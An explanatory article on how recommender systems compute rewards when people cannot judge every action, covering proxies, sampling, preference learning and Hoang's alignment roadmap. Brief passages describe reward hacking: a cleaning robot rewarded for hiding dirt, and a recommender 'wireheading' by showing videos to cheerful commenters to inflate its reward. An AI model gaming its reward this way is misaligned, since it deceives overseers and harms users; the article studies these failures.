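# Computing Rewards Automatically When People Cannot Judge Every Action

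## What is a computed reward, and where is it used?

A computed reward is a number that software assigns to a learning system's action to estimate how good the action was when no person has judged it. The system learns to repeat actions that earned high numbers and drop those that earned low ones. In games the number is already available, because an Atari game keeps a score and a match of Go ends with a winner. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that most tasks outside games have no built-in score, and that the standard of success exists only in what the user intends. The people who build systems for these tasks therefore have to construct the number. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees next, need a computed reward for nearly every item they show.

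### One choice by a video service

Suppose Ana has just finished a ten-minute film on mending a bicycle, and the video service has to pick what to play next. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, picking a video is an *action*. The *state* is what the service knows about Ana at that moment, mostly the list of things she has watched. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, describes it as the system's behaviour, a mapping from observations to actions. The *reward* is the number the service receives afterwards, say one point for every minute Ana watches.

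The *true objective* is whatever the designers or users want the system to achieve, whether or not anybody can measure it. It is probably not minutes watched. For Ana, it might be that she is glad, thinking back over the evening, that she watched. The service cannot measure that, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective, such as watch time or a tap on the like button. Either can mislead. For example, Ana may sit through a video she later regrets, or get everything she needs from the first forty seconds of a better one. The company also has its own aims, such as long-term engagement or sales, so "the true objective" is ambiguous unless we specify whose objective it is.

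### From the catalogue to the screen

A large catalogue holds too many items to examine closely for each request, so recommenders work in stages. A current example is xAI's *x algorithm*, the published code behind the "For You" feed of the social network X. The blogger nisalrenuja (2026) dates its first release to January 2026 and a major update to May. The code first gathers candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a global pool of posts. One model searches the global pool by turning the user and every post into lists of numbers and keeping the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's, according to BestHub's *Inside X's New For‑You Recommendation Pipeline*, a guide for people who post on X. Filters then remove unsuitable items.

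Next, a larger model estimates the probability of each action the user might take on each remaining post: liking it, replying, sharing it, lingering over it, or following its author. A weighted sum called a *value formula* combines these probabilities into one score per post. The highest-scoring posts go forward, and a last round of filters removes duplicates and posts that advertisers would not want to appear beside. The service logs what it showed and what the user did, and engineers use the log to train the next version.

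xAI says that its model has replaced every feature that engineers used to design by hand. The weights are a separate matter. A model can learn from data that Ana will like a video with a probability of 20 percent, but no quantity of data about likes reveals how many minutes of watching a like is worth. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision does not stay fixed. When Twitter, as X was then called, published an earlier version of its ranking code, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that platforms tend to change such weights frequently.

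In Ana's case, the service might score a video by its predicted minutes of watching plus ten times the probability of a like (the numbers here are invented).

| Candidate | Predicted minutes | Probability of a like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second repair film | 5 | 20% | 7.0 |
| A compilation of bicycle crashes | 8 | 5% | 8.5 |
| A touring documentary | 4 | 10% | 5.0 |

The crash compilation scores higher. If the designers had multiplied the probability of a like by thirty instead of ten, the repair film would have scored higher, by 11 to 9.5, even with the same predictions.

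### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Ana watches the compilation for three minutes, does not like it, and closes the app. The service now has two numbers for the video, 8.5 and 3, and uses them for different purposes.

The 8.5 is the *ranking score*, which the service computed before Ana saw anything and uses only to compare candidates. Adding a hundred points to every candidate's score would not change what she sees. The 3 is the *training reward*, which software computed afterwards from what Ana did. Training uses it to make the policy slightly less likely to choose crash compilations in similar situations.

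A third number, the *company metric*, measures how a whole version of the system performs over days or weeks. One example is retention, the share of users who come back within a stated period. Suppose the engineers want to know whether a like should count for thirty minutes instead of ten. They run an *A/B test*, in which they give randomly chosen users the changed system, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the company metric between the two groups. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change.

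Distinguishing between the numbers helps locate a fault. In Ana's case, the prediction was wrong, which more data may well fix. If she had watched for eight minutes, the prediction would have been nearly right, but the service still wouldn't know whether crash compilations make people more likely to return next month. That would be a fault in the choice of reward, which better predictions would not fix. The company metric can also be at fault, because people return to services for many reasons besides being glad of the time they spent there.

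Training a model directly on the company metric instead of a training reward is difficult because an A/B test gives one comparison for each version tested, while a model that chooses among videos has to learn which of its choices helped. Leike and colleagues describe the same difficulty in Go, where a player knows who won but has to work out which moves won the game. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A reward for each action makes the problem far easier, but that reward may not track the metric.

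Companies also use a cheaper test before they expose any users to a change. They hide some of the items in an old log and check whether the new system ranks the hidden items near the top. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) treats A/B tests as the gold standard and argues that these offline scores correlate too poorly with them to be trusted. Its writers, most of whom worked at the advertising company Criteo, had reason to stress this weakness because the position paper promotes a rival method, simulation. But they cited several earlier comparisons that had found the same mismatch.

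### Predicting what users do, and learning from reward

Many recommenders never receive a reward in the strict sense. Xin, Arapakis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* that developers have often trained them much as they train language models. The model sees the items a user has interacted with so far and predicts the next one, and training reduces the gap between the prediction and what the user did. This procedure doesn't measure whether the user was glad of the choice, so a model can accurately predict choices that the user later regrets.

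Reinforcement learning sets a different target. In the notation of Xin and colleagues, the policy should maximise the expected value of

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the user at step $t$, $a_t$ is the item recommended, $r$ is the reward for that choice, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. Take $\gamma = 0.9$. A video that earns 8 now and leaves Ana in a mood to earn the service only 2 at the next step is worth 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8. One that earns 3 now and 10 at the next step is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. A system that looks one step ahead picks the first video, and one that maximises the sum picks the second.

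The designer chooses the reward $r$. Xin and colleagues mention giving a purchase a higher reward than a click, rewarding unfamiliar items to keep the recommendations varied, or using watch time. In their experiments, they added a second output, which learned from rewards, to existing shopping recommenders that predict the next item. On records from two online shops, the combined models placed the right item among their top suggestions more often than the original models did, especially when the customer went on to buy it. Because this result comes from old logs, a kind of evidence that Aouali and colleagues distrust, it is only weak evidence of what live customers would have done.

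Both designs therefore need a computed measure of value, but at different points. Designers of a predictive recommender supply it after the prediction, in the weights of the value formula, while designers using reinforcement learning supply it before training, in the reward. Software has to apply the measure to every candidate or every logged action, and no later stage of the pipeline will detect a poor measure.

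Reinforcement learning was in commercial use by 2022, though Li still asked why so few companies had adopted it. Google had used it for recommendations, Meta had built a platform for uses such as deciding which notifications to send, and the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi used it to match drivers with passengers. Li also lists InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human feedback.

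A recommender also cannot experiment as freely as a program learning an Atari game, because users leave a service that experiments on them too much. Recommenders therefore learn mostly from logs, which contain rewards only for items shown under an earlier policy. One statistical remedy is to weight each logged reward by how many times more likely the new policy is to show that item than the old policy was. Aouali and colleagues work through a case with about a million items, a thousand kinds of situation and a billion logged displays, in which the old policy showed something other than its top-ranked item one time in a hundred. In a given situation, most of the alternatives were then never shown. About a hundred received a single click by chance, and for each of those the method estimates a click rate of 10,000 percent, when the true rate is one percent.

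A *reward model* learns from a sample of judgements or outcomes to predict the reward of new actions. This relies on the assumption that similar actions earn similar rewards in similar situations. Reward models make large-scale training possible, but they also mean that many of the rewards a system learns from are guesses.

### How researchers came to state the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named the general form of this problem *scalable oversight*. The designer has a way to evaluate the true objective, such as asking a person, but it is impractical to use often. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user looks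 pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns only from visible dirt can be rewarded for hiding dirt instead of removing it.

Amodei and colleagues proposed using the scarce evaluations to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward. The robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions, although its designers still judge it on all of them. Learning from those occasions alone would be very slow. To use the others, the robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts that answer. It could also learn when each prediction holds. Hiding dirt makes the visible check a poor predictor of the true reward, so a robot that relies on the check would avoid hiding dirt. These ideas were a research agenda, and the first experiment they suggested was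 a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random tenth of the attempts.

Leike and colleagues built a research programme on one of these ideas, the reward model. A person gives feedback on some of the system's behaviour, the reward model learns from that feedback, and the policy trains against the reward model. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The person no longer has to comment on every interaction, which Leike and colleagues considered "usually not practical", and engineers can ask separately whether the reward model has captured the person's intentions and whether the policy is pursuing them. The scheme assumes that a model can learn intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Both assumptions are harder to defend for a recommender than for a cleaning robot,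 because the outcome of a recommendation may be how somebody feels next month. Leike and colleagues also considered only one system serving one user, so they set aside a question that a video service has to answer, which is whose preferences should count when users disagree.

*A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) divides the design of an aligned system into five steps, four of which are devoted to working out the reward. Its main case for urgency is that human-level AI might arrive soon, but the revised text of 2020 adds a case based on recommenders already in use. Hoang wrote that YouTube had been serving more views than Google served searches since 2016, and that its recommender had suggested most of them, so a system with a crude objective was already influencing what a huge public watched. He also held recommenders indirectly responsible for thousands of deaths, in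 a paper he described as largely speculative. That claim is much harder to establish, and the argument from scale does not depend on it. Hoang added that people could hardly supervise a large recommender or take over its work, because it processes so much data.

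## Why can people not supply the reward themselves?

Simple arithmetic supports Hoang's claim that people could hardly supervise a large recommender. Suppose a service makes five billion recommendations a day and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one. Ten seconds is a low estimate, because a rater would need ten minutes just to watch Ana's film on bicycle repair. Judging everything would take

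$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \text{ seconds}}{3{,}600 \text{ seconds per hour}} \approx 13.9 \text{ million hours}$$

of work every day, which would occupy about 1.7 million people for eight hours each. That covers only the recommendations that users saw. If the service scores a thousand candidates for each one it shows, and people have to do that scoring too, it needs 1.7 billion people, about a fifth of the world's population.

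Five billion is an assumption, but some real services are much larger. In 2023, Twitter's recommender ran about five billion times a day, filling a feed with many posts each time, and the company served over 150 billion posts a day. YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026) gives an average of 200 billion daily views for Shorts, its short-video feed. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted every start or replay of a Short as a view, so some of those views are replays that the recommender did not choose. Even if nine in ten were replays, 20 billion would remain.

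*TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn recommender that handles about 20,000 requests a second and scores roughly 500 to 1,200 candidates for each. The table uses the same ten seconds per judgment and eight-hour working day for all of these figures. Its LinkedIn figure is based on the assumption that requests arrive at this rate 24 hours a day.

| What people would have to judge | Number a day | People needed |
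|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, as assumed above | 5 billion | 1.7 million |
| Posts served by Twitter | 150 billion | 52 million |
| Views of Shorts on YouTube | 200 billion | 69 million |
| Candidates in the system of Xu and colleagues | 0.9 to 2.1 trillion | 300 to 720 million |

Google employs one of the better-known rating workforces to evaluate its search results. It had over 10,000 people in 2020, according to a company video transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*. If 10,000 people each spent ten seconds on a judgement, they would make 28.8 million judgements in an eight-hour day, a little over half a percent of the five billion.

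### Obstacles that money does not remove

A recommender has to score its candidates while the user waits. *MUSE* (2025), which describes an advertising system at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, puts the usual limit at a few hundred milliseconds, and Twitter's whole pipeline took under 1.5 seconds on average. People are too slow to compute the ranking score. Even if a company hired a thousand people to judge a thousand candidates at once, each would still need ten seconds. But people could still supply the training reward, which the service needs only after the user has acted. Somebody could judge Ana's video the next morning, and the engineers could still train on the verdict.

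Asking Ana about every clip would interrupt her viewing. If she watches fifteen-second clips and spends ten seconds on a question after each one, the questions take up 40 percent of her time. She will probably soon stop answering, or stop watching. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and acknowledges that not everyone responds. Facebook asks users whether a post was "worth your time", and Meta, its owner, uses the answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile.

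Outside raters can answer questions without bothering Ana, but they don't know what she likes. According to Tubefilter (2021), YouTube's Cristos Goodrow called the site "a collection of millions of niches" and said that only a fraction of a percent of viewers watch even the largest channels. A rater who has never mended a bicycle can check that the repair film is clear and accurate, but can't tell whether Ana already knows everything in it. Her recorded behaviour is also hard for a stranger to interpret. Meta notes that a like is a strong sign of value from some people, but that time spent reading may be more informative for those who never use the button. Studying Ana's history first would take the rater far longer than ten seconds and would raise a privacy problem.

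Outside raters can judge search results more easily, because strangers can often agree on whether a page answers a query, but they have no comparable shared standard for what Ana should watch after dinner. Google shows its raters two sets of results for the same query, one from the current system and one from a proposed change, and asks how well the pages in each set match the query.

Nobody can judge an effect that has not happened yet. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), Google engineers working on YouTube's recommender, say that the field has no clear oracle for user satisfaction, meaning no source that reliably gives the right answer. They say satisfaction shows only in sparse and noisy signals over days or weeks. If a run of crash compilations leads Ana to give up the service in March, neither she nor a rater could have reported that in January.

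The value of a recommendation also depends on what the service could have shown instead. To know whether the crash compilation was a good choice, we would need to know how Ana's evening would have gone if the service had shown her the repair film instead. Software can't observe that either, since logs hold feedback only on what users saw. But it can estimate the difference by comparing the records of millions of people who saw different things, which no individual rater can do.

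### Judging a sample instead

So far the argument has assumed that somebody must judge every action. Pollsters don't interview every voter, and a service that wants to know how good its recommendations are can draw a random sample in the same way. If a share $p$ of recommendations deserves approval, the number of judgements needed to estimate $p$ to within a margin $e$ is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} \approx 9{,}600.$$

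The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, the margin here is one percentage point, and $p = 0.5$ is the value that requires the most judgements. The formula does not include the total number of recommendations, so 9,600 judgements are enough whether a site makes five million recommendations a day or five billion. At ten seconds each, four people can finish them in a day.

This is a strong objection. Large companies already have people review samples, which lets them evaluate a system whose actions people could never reward one by one. Meta has people label samples of the views on Facebook and Instagram to estimate "prevalence", the percentage of all views that were of content breaking a given rule. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence.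 Google's *Transparency Report* gives a similar figure for YouTube, the Violative View Rate, which reviewers produce from a sample of views.

However, a sample of this size covers about one recommendation in 520,000. If Ana sees a hundred recommendations a day, a rater will judge one of them roughly every fourteen years. The sample may show engineers that 62 percent of recommendations deserve approval, which is useful, but like an A/B test result, it doesn't show which choices to change. Google says that its search ratings measure how well the system works and have no direct effect on where a page appears.

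The average is also too imprecise to guide many small improvements. If the engineers collect 9,600 judgements for each of two versions of the system, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 1.4 percentage points. A change that raises approval by half a percentage point would usually be too small to detect.

### Errors too rare for a sample

Reviewers also have to label larger samples when the thing they are measuring is rare. Meta gives a hypothetical estimate that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views show adult nudity. To get a range that narrow from a simple random sample, reviewers would have to label about 730,000 views. For the rarest violations, Meta often finds too few examples to estimate a rate and gives only an upper limit, such as "no more than 4 views in 10,000".

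Hoang considers a system that is right 99.9999 percent of the time. It is wrong once in a million decisions, so at five billion decisions a day it makes 5,000 errors daily. The chance that a random sample of 9,600 contains even one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{9600} \approx 1\%.$$

The reviewers will almost certainly find nothing wrong. But at 95 percent confidence, a sample of that size with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 3,200, or 1.6 million errors a day. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 5,000 errors, reviewers would have to make about three million judgements, a day's work for roughly a thousand people. A large company could afford that, but it would get only a handful of examples of errors.

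How much this matters depends on how harmful the error is. It matters little if the 5,000 people each see a dull video. Hoang is concerned with decisions that may be "unboundedly wrong", where the harm of a single case has no obvious limit. For example, the service might recommend a video on extreme fasting to somebody with an eating disorder, and a high approval rate among everyone else does not make up for that.

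Reviewers can find more problems by checking the items most likely to have them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Software scores every item for risk, and the chance that an item enters the daily sample rises with both its risk score and its number of views. The estimate then corrects for the unequal chances, so an item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. Across three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. A language model labels over a million items a day, but that is still a sample, because people on a service of this size may see tens of millions of different items in a day.

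An elevenfold gain would raise the 1 percent chance in Hoang's case to about 10 percent. Even that is optimistic, because the method depends on risk scores that are related to the error. Pinterest knows what it is looking for and has models trained to spot it. An error of a kind nobody anticipated may have a risk score no higher than average. In that case, the weighted sample will be no more likely to contain it than an unweighted one.

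### Learning from a few judged episodes

A service that samples ends up with a few thousand careful judgements and billions of actions that nobody has judged. Amodei and colleagues call learning under these conditions *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. Their cleaning robot, which rarely sees its true reward, is one case. The judgements may cover single actions or *episodes*, which are complete attempts at a task, such as one of Ana's visits to the app. With $N$ episodes, the aim is to maximise the average reward over all of them,

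$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i,$$

but the system can observe $R_i$ only when episode $i$ belongs to a small judged set $L$. Learning from $L$ alone is the slow baseline that other methods have to beat.

The most direct way to handle missing rewards is *supervised reward learning*, in which a reward model predicts them and training gives the predictions less weight than people's ratings because they are less certain. Suppose Ana and other users have rated ten visits out of a thousand, and they gave high ratings to the visits in which they saved a video for later. The model might then assign 0.8 to an unrated visit that includes a save, and training might give that visit half the weight of a rated one.

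Unjudged episodes are useful even without a predicted reward, because they show what tends to follow what. Suppose the rated visits show that people are unhappy after a long run of crash videos, and the unrated visits show how often one crash video leads to a long run. The system can then lower its estimate of the value of showing the first crash video, although nobody rated that choice by itself. Amodei and colleagues list two versions of this idea. One uses the unjudged episodes to improve estimates of long-term value directly, and the other uses them to build a model of how situations change.

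It also matters whether the episodes to judge are chosen at random or by the system. In the active setting, which Amodei and colleagues found more interesting than the random one, the system requests judgements where they would teach it most, and tries to make few requests. A video service might send its survey question only after visits whose reward is hard for the model to predict, so that each interruption yields more information. For rare errors, Hoang similarly proposes that a system should measure its confidence and ask for help when it is very unsure. That would catch some of the 5,000 daily errors, but not those the system makes with high confidence.

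*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the reward is available only in a small range of settings but the system must also act well in a wider range without it. A recommender's situation is often closer to this version than to the random version. The people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them, and last month's answers cannot cover a video format that creators invented this week. A reward model can therefore fit every judgement it was trained on and still be wrong about people and videos that those judgements don't cover.

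Amodei and colleagues also suggest *distant supervision*, in which people provide information about the system's decisions in aggregate instead of judging each one. The 9,600 random judgements could serve this purpose. If the reward model predicts that users would approve of 80 percent of recommendations, but the figure in the sample is 62 percent, the engineers know that some predictions are too high. They would still have to find out which ones, and an error that affects one recommendation in a million would not noticeably change either percentage.

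## What must a system that computes rewards contain?

Four of the five steps in Hoang's roadmap concern computing the reward. The system has to collect reliable data, infer the state of the world from them, score how desirable that state is, and turn the score into a reward. The fifth step is to choose actions that earn a high reward. Hoang separates the steps mainly to explain them, and one program may do several. In X's recommender, for example, logs supply the data, a model predicts what a user will do with a post, and the weights in the value formula stand in for desirability. The model predicts only what the user does on the site, whereas Hoang wants the system to estimate effects in the wider world too.

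### One health video, five jobs

Suppose a video claims that hibiscus tea can replace tablets for high blood pressure, and a video service has to decide whether to recommend the video to Ana, who takes such tablets. The service starts with watch time, likes and comments. To judge the video's effects, it would also need medical evidence about the tea and some record of whether viewers stopped taking their tablets. Without these, every later step depends on comments that the tea's sellers may have written. Hoang suggests investing in better data, such as satellite images from which software can estimate poverty, and using electronic signatures to expose forgeries. But better data can also be more intrusive, since few viewers want a video service to know which medicines they take.

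The second job is to work out what the data mean. Hoang proposes Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a theory $T$ after seeing data $D$:

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(D)}.$$

Suppose the system starts by giving the tea a 5 percent chance of working, and finds that nearly all the comments report success. If the tea works, such comments have a 90 percent chance of appearing. If it doesn't, they might still have a 60 percent chance, because people who feel better are more likely to write. The probability that the tea works then rises only to about 7 percent. A system that overlooks who tends to comment might think such comments had only a 1 percent chance of appearing if the tea didn't work, and would then give the tea an 83 percent chance of working.

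Then the system has to score the possible outcomes. Perhaps most viewers enjoy the video and keep taking their tablets, while a few switch to tea and one of them has a stroke. If the scoring counts only enjoyment, the video gets a high score even though the system has correctly inferred that the tea is useless.

The fourth job, turning these scores into a reward, may fail if the recommender can raise its reward by distorting the data. A recommender with a perfect reward can still do harm at the fifth job, for instance by showing the video to thousands of patients to see what reward it earns. Hoang suggests that the recommender simulate the likely consequences before acting. He calls this last component "the real danger" because it is the only one that acts on the world.

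### Learning what one person prefers

For the desirability scores, one of Hoang's proposals is to ask people to compare things in pairs. The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that a person has a hidden score $\theta$ (theta) for each option, and that the chance of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

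Suppose Ana's hidden score is 2 for a cardiologist's talk on blood pressure and 1 for the tea video. The difference is 1, so she chooses the talk with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73 percent. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 50 percent.

Learning reverses this process by estimating scores from choices. If Ana chooses the talk in eight comparisons out of ten, the score difference that best fits her choices is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. Her choices don't determine the scores themselves, since scores of 1.39 and 0 predict the same choices as 101.39 and 100.

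The model can pool Ana's answers about many videos, so she doesn't have to answer the same question repeatedly. If her choices imply odds of 4 to 1 for the talk over the tea video, and 3 to 1 for the tea video over an advertisement for supplements, the model predicts odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 92 percent, that she would choose the talk over the advertisement, even though she never compared them. This prediction assumes that her preferences are consistent. If she would choose the advertisement over the talk, no set of scores fits all three choices.

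Hoang also describes a version that learns a reward model from Ana's earlier comparisons, so it can score videos she has never seen. It represents each video as a list of features and learns how much weight she gives each feature. Her comparisons might show, for example, that she cares more about medical accuracy than about length.

The idea of estimating scores from paired comparisons is much older than recommender systems. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) traces it from Thurstone's work in 1927 and Zermelo's in 1929 to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. Chess ratings use a similar method, and chatbot developers collect comparisons for the same purpose. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes an early public dataset from Anthropic with over 160,000 pairs of responses, each marked to show which response a person preferred.

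People could give each video a rating instead. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, decided against ratings for their project because they worried that contributors would overuse the ends of the scale or interpret it differently from one another. For example, mathematics videos reviewed by very rigorous people may get lower reliability ratings than videos on a topic with lenient reviewers.

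Comparisons can also be faster than direct ratings. In a survey for *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.71 seconds per item for comparisons and 27.28 seconds for direct ratings. This advantage may not carry over to videos, because a person has to watch both before comparing them. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that comparisons seem more mentally demanding and may lead to fewer contributors, but they hope the judgements will be more thoughtful. A comparison also doesn't show whether either video was worth watching, since Ana can pick the better of two and still regret watching both.

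### Combining people who disagree

A model of Ana's preferences isn't enough to decide what to recommend to millions of people. Suppose five viewers give the tea video scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and −100. The mean is −17.6 and the median, the middle score, is 3. If the fifth viewer is exaggerating because he wants the video recommended less, the median is the better summary, because lowering his score further would not change it. But if he stopped taking his tablets after watching it and had a stroke, the median leaves out the most important fact about the video.

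Hoang favours *majority judgment*, which takes the score at a chosen point in the distribution, often the median. Designers could instead choose the tenth percentile, which here would give −100. This would protect a harmed minority, but it would also let any tenth of the users block a video. Theorems in *social choice*, the study of how to combine preferences, rule out a perfect method. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Hoang therefore settles for scores good enough to avoid catastrophic outcomes.

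All of this assumes that one person's score of 3 means the same as another's. In the standard theory of utility, multiplying all of a person's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves that person's preferences unchanged, but it can change the group's decision, as this example shows.

| Video | John | Jane | Total | Total with John's scores multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
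| Cardiologist's talk | 1 | 60 | 61 | 160 |
| Tea video | 2 | 20 | 22 | 220 |

John prefers the tea video in both cases, but it wins only when his scores are larger. The Bradley-Terry model does not remove this problem, because it gives people who choose more consistently larger differences between scores. Someone who answers carefully can therefore appear to care more than someone who answers carelessly. One remedy is to rescale the scores using videos that both people have judged. If the gap between two such videos is four times as large in Jane's scores as in John's, software can multiply all of John's scores by four. This assumes that John and Jane care equally about the difference between those two videos, which nobody can check directly.

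Once the scores are comparable, software can combine them for each decision without holding a new vote. Hoang calls this approach *virtual democracy* and cites a food donation project that used a model of each participant's preferences to vote on who should receive food. Participants could interact with their own models, which Hoang thinks helped them trust the result.

### Choices and considered wishes

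Even a perfect model of Ana's choices might give her something she doesn't want to want. In Hoang's example, a person prefers to watch a cat video but would prefer to prefer mathematics videos. He calls the second kind of wish a *volition*. A recommender trained on clicks learns the preference for the cat video. *X vous montre l'inverse de ce que vous aimez* (2026), in the French outlet Atlantico, makes a political version of this complaint. It says that X's recommender treats a user's outrage as agreement and so departs from the convictions the user would declare. The article's headline adds that nobody in Europe can yet verify this.

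Hoang tentatively suggests trusting what people say when asked more than preferences that software infers from their behaviour. This is a sensible start, but people's answers can also be biased. Ana may say she wants mathematics videos because that sounds better, and then be content with cat videos. Tournesol, the project that Hoang and his colleagues describe, records how long contributors take to answer and how they move the slider, partly to find out which answers come from careful thought.

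Hoang goes further and suggests predicting what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more deeply. He argues that views on slavery and on discrimination against women have changed enormously, so some of today's views will probably look wrong too. But nobody can observe the better-informed Ana, and a company could claim that she would have approved of almost anything. Hoang accepts that people may be repelled by what their better-informed selves would want, and he considers persuading them an unsolved problem, more for psychology than for computer science.

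### From a desirability score to a reward

The obvious reward is the expected desirability score, calculated by multiplying the score of each possible state of the world by its probability and adding up the results. Hoang thinks this is probably a bad idea, because a recommender could then earn a high reward by corrupting the calculation. Suppose the system estimates viewers' health from their comments. A policy that shows the tea video mainly to people who write cheerful comments will raise that estimate, and therefore the reward, without making anybody healthier. The recommender can learn this policy without understanding why it works, since training strengthens whatever choices came before high rewards. Researchers call the general problem *wireheading*.

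Hoang's first proposal is to lower the reward when the data or the calculations are unreliable. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be

$$R = E[S] - \lambda\,\sigma,$$

where $E[S]$ is the expected desirability score, $\sigma$ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible scores are spread, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a new health video is equally likely to be worth 10 or −2, so that its expected score is 4 and its standard deviation is 6. A doctor could find out which it is, at a cost equivalent to 2 points. The service would then show the video only if it were good, and would earn 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3 after paying the doctor.

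Without a penalty, the policy earns a reward of 4 by showing the video unreviewed, so it skips the doctor's review. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the unreviewed video earns only 1, and the policy gets a higher reward by paying for the review.

The penalty has drawbacks. Hoang notes that better data and more careful computation use resources that could have gone towards the desirable outcomes. A penalty for uncertainty would also disadvantage new creators and less common languages, because the service has little data about them. Like asking for help only when unsure, it also fails to catch mistakes the system is confident about, since a system that is sure the tea works receives almost no penalty.

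Hoang's second proposal is to reward the system for improving the components that compute its reward. For example, the recommender's reward would rise if it replaced its collection of comments with a reliable medical survey. Hoang expects the first versions of these components to have flaws, and warns that optimising even a slightly wrong score may backfire. AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it readily accepts correction. Hoang calls his version *programmed corrigibility* because the reward itself would encourage the corrections.

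But something has to distinguish an improvement from a change that merely produces higher scores. If the existing reward computation makes that decision, its flaws will affect the decision too. Hoang says it is unclear how best to create these incentives, and that estimating each component's performance is an open problem. He also proposes running many copies of each component and combining their outputs, so that one crashed or hacked copy has little effect, but he does not know how to add better copies safely.

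Hoang also says that the search for a language in which software could report the likely states of the world is almost unexplored, and that researchers have neglected the difference between preferences and volitions. He calls much of the proposal speculative and expects it to contain "gaps and false good ideas". The roadmap reports no experiment showing that the five parts work together, so it is best read as a list of what a complete system would need.

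### Tournesol, a partial implementation

Researchers have built some of these parts. Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, and its browser extension shows the resulting recommendations on YouTube's home page. Hoang, one of its founders, told VentureBeat (*Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*) that he and a few friends had spent a year developing it in their spare time.

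A contributor selects two videos and moves a slider towards the one that Tournesol should recommend more widely. Nine optional questions cover qualities such as being "reliable and not misleading", so a contributor could compare the tea video with the cardiologist's talk on that point alone. Because the slider records how strongly somebody prefers a video, Tournesol uses a generalised Bradley-Terry model. If $r$ is the slider's position, from −1 to 1, and $d$ is the difference between the contributor's hidden scores for the two videos, the likelihood of each position is

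$$p(r \mid d) = \frac{d\,e^{rd}}{2\sinh d}.$$

The software finds the scores that best fit all of a contributor's comparisons, while pulling them slightly towards zero so that they stay finite. Under the settings that Hoang and colleagues published, if a contributor makes only one comparison, the two videos' scores differ by about 1.7 points when the slider is halfway to one side and by 10 points when it is at the end. People who favour extreme slider positions can therefore still have much larger scores than others, which is one of the problems that comparisons were meant to avoid.

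Later steps reduce the effect. Tournesol's software rescales each contributor's scores by comparing them with those of up to 100 trusted, active contributors who judged some of the same videos. It then combines everyone's scores with a method based on the median and converts the results to a range from −100 to 100. To defend against fake accounts, Tournesol limits the influence of contributors it cannot verify.

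By August 2023, over 7,000 Tournesol contributors had made more than 137,000 comparisons of over 27,000 videos, so the average video had appeared in about ten comparisons. At that time, Tournesol's recommendations reached over 7,000 users through its website and its Firefox and Chrome extension. The extension's page in the Firefox store lists 1,707 users.

These numbers are tiny compared with YouTube's, but each score can be reused whenever the same video is recommended. The drawback is that everyone's recommendations depend on the same judgement. Tournesol's scores rate whether it should recommend a video widely, so they cannot show that Ana already knows everything in a good film about bicycle repair.

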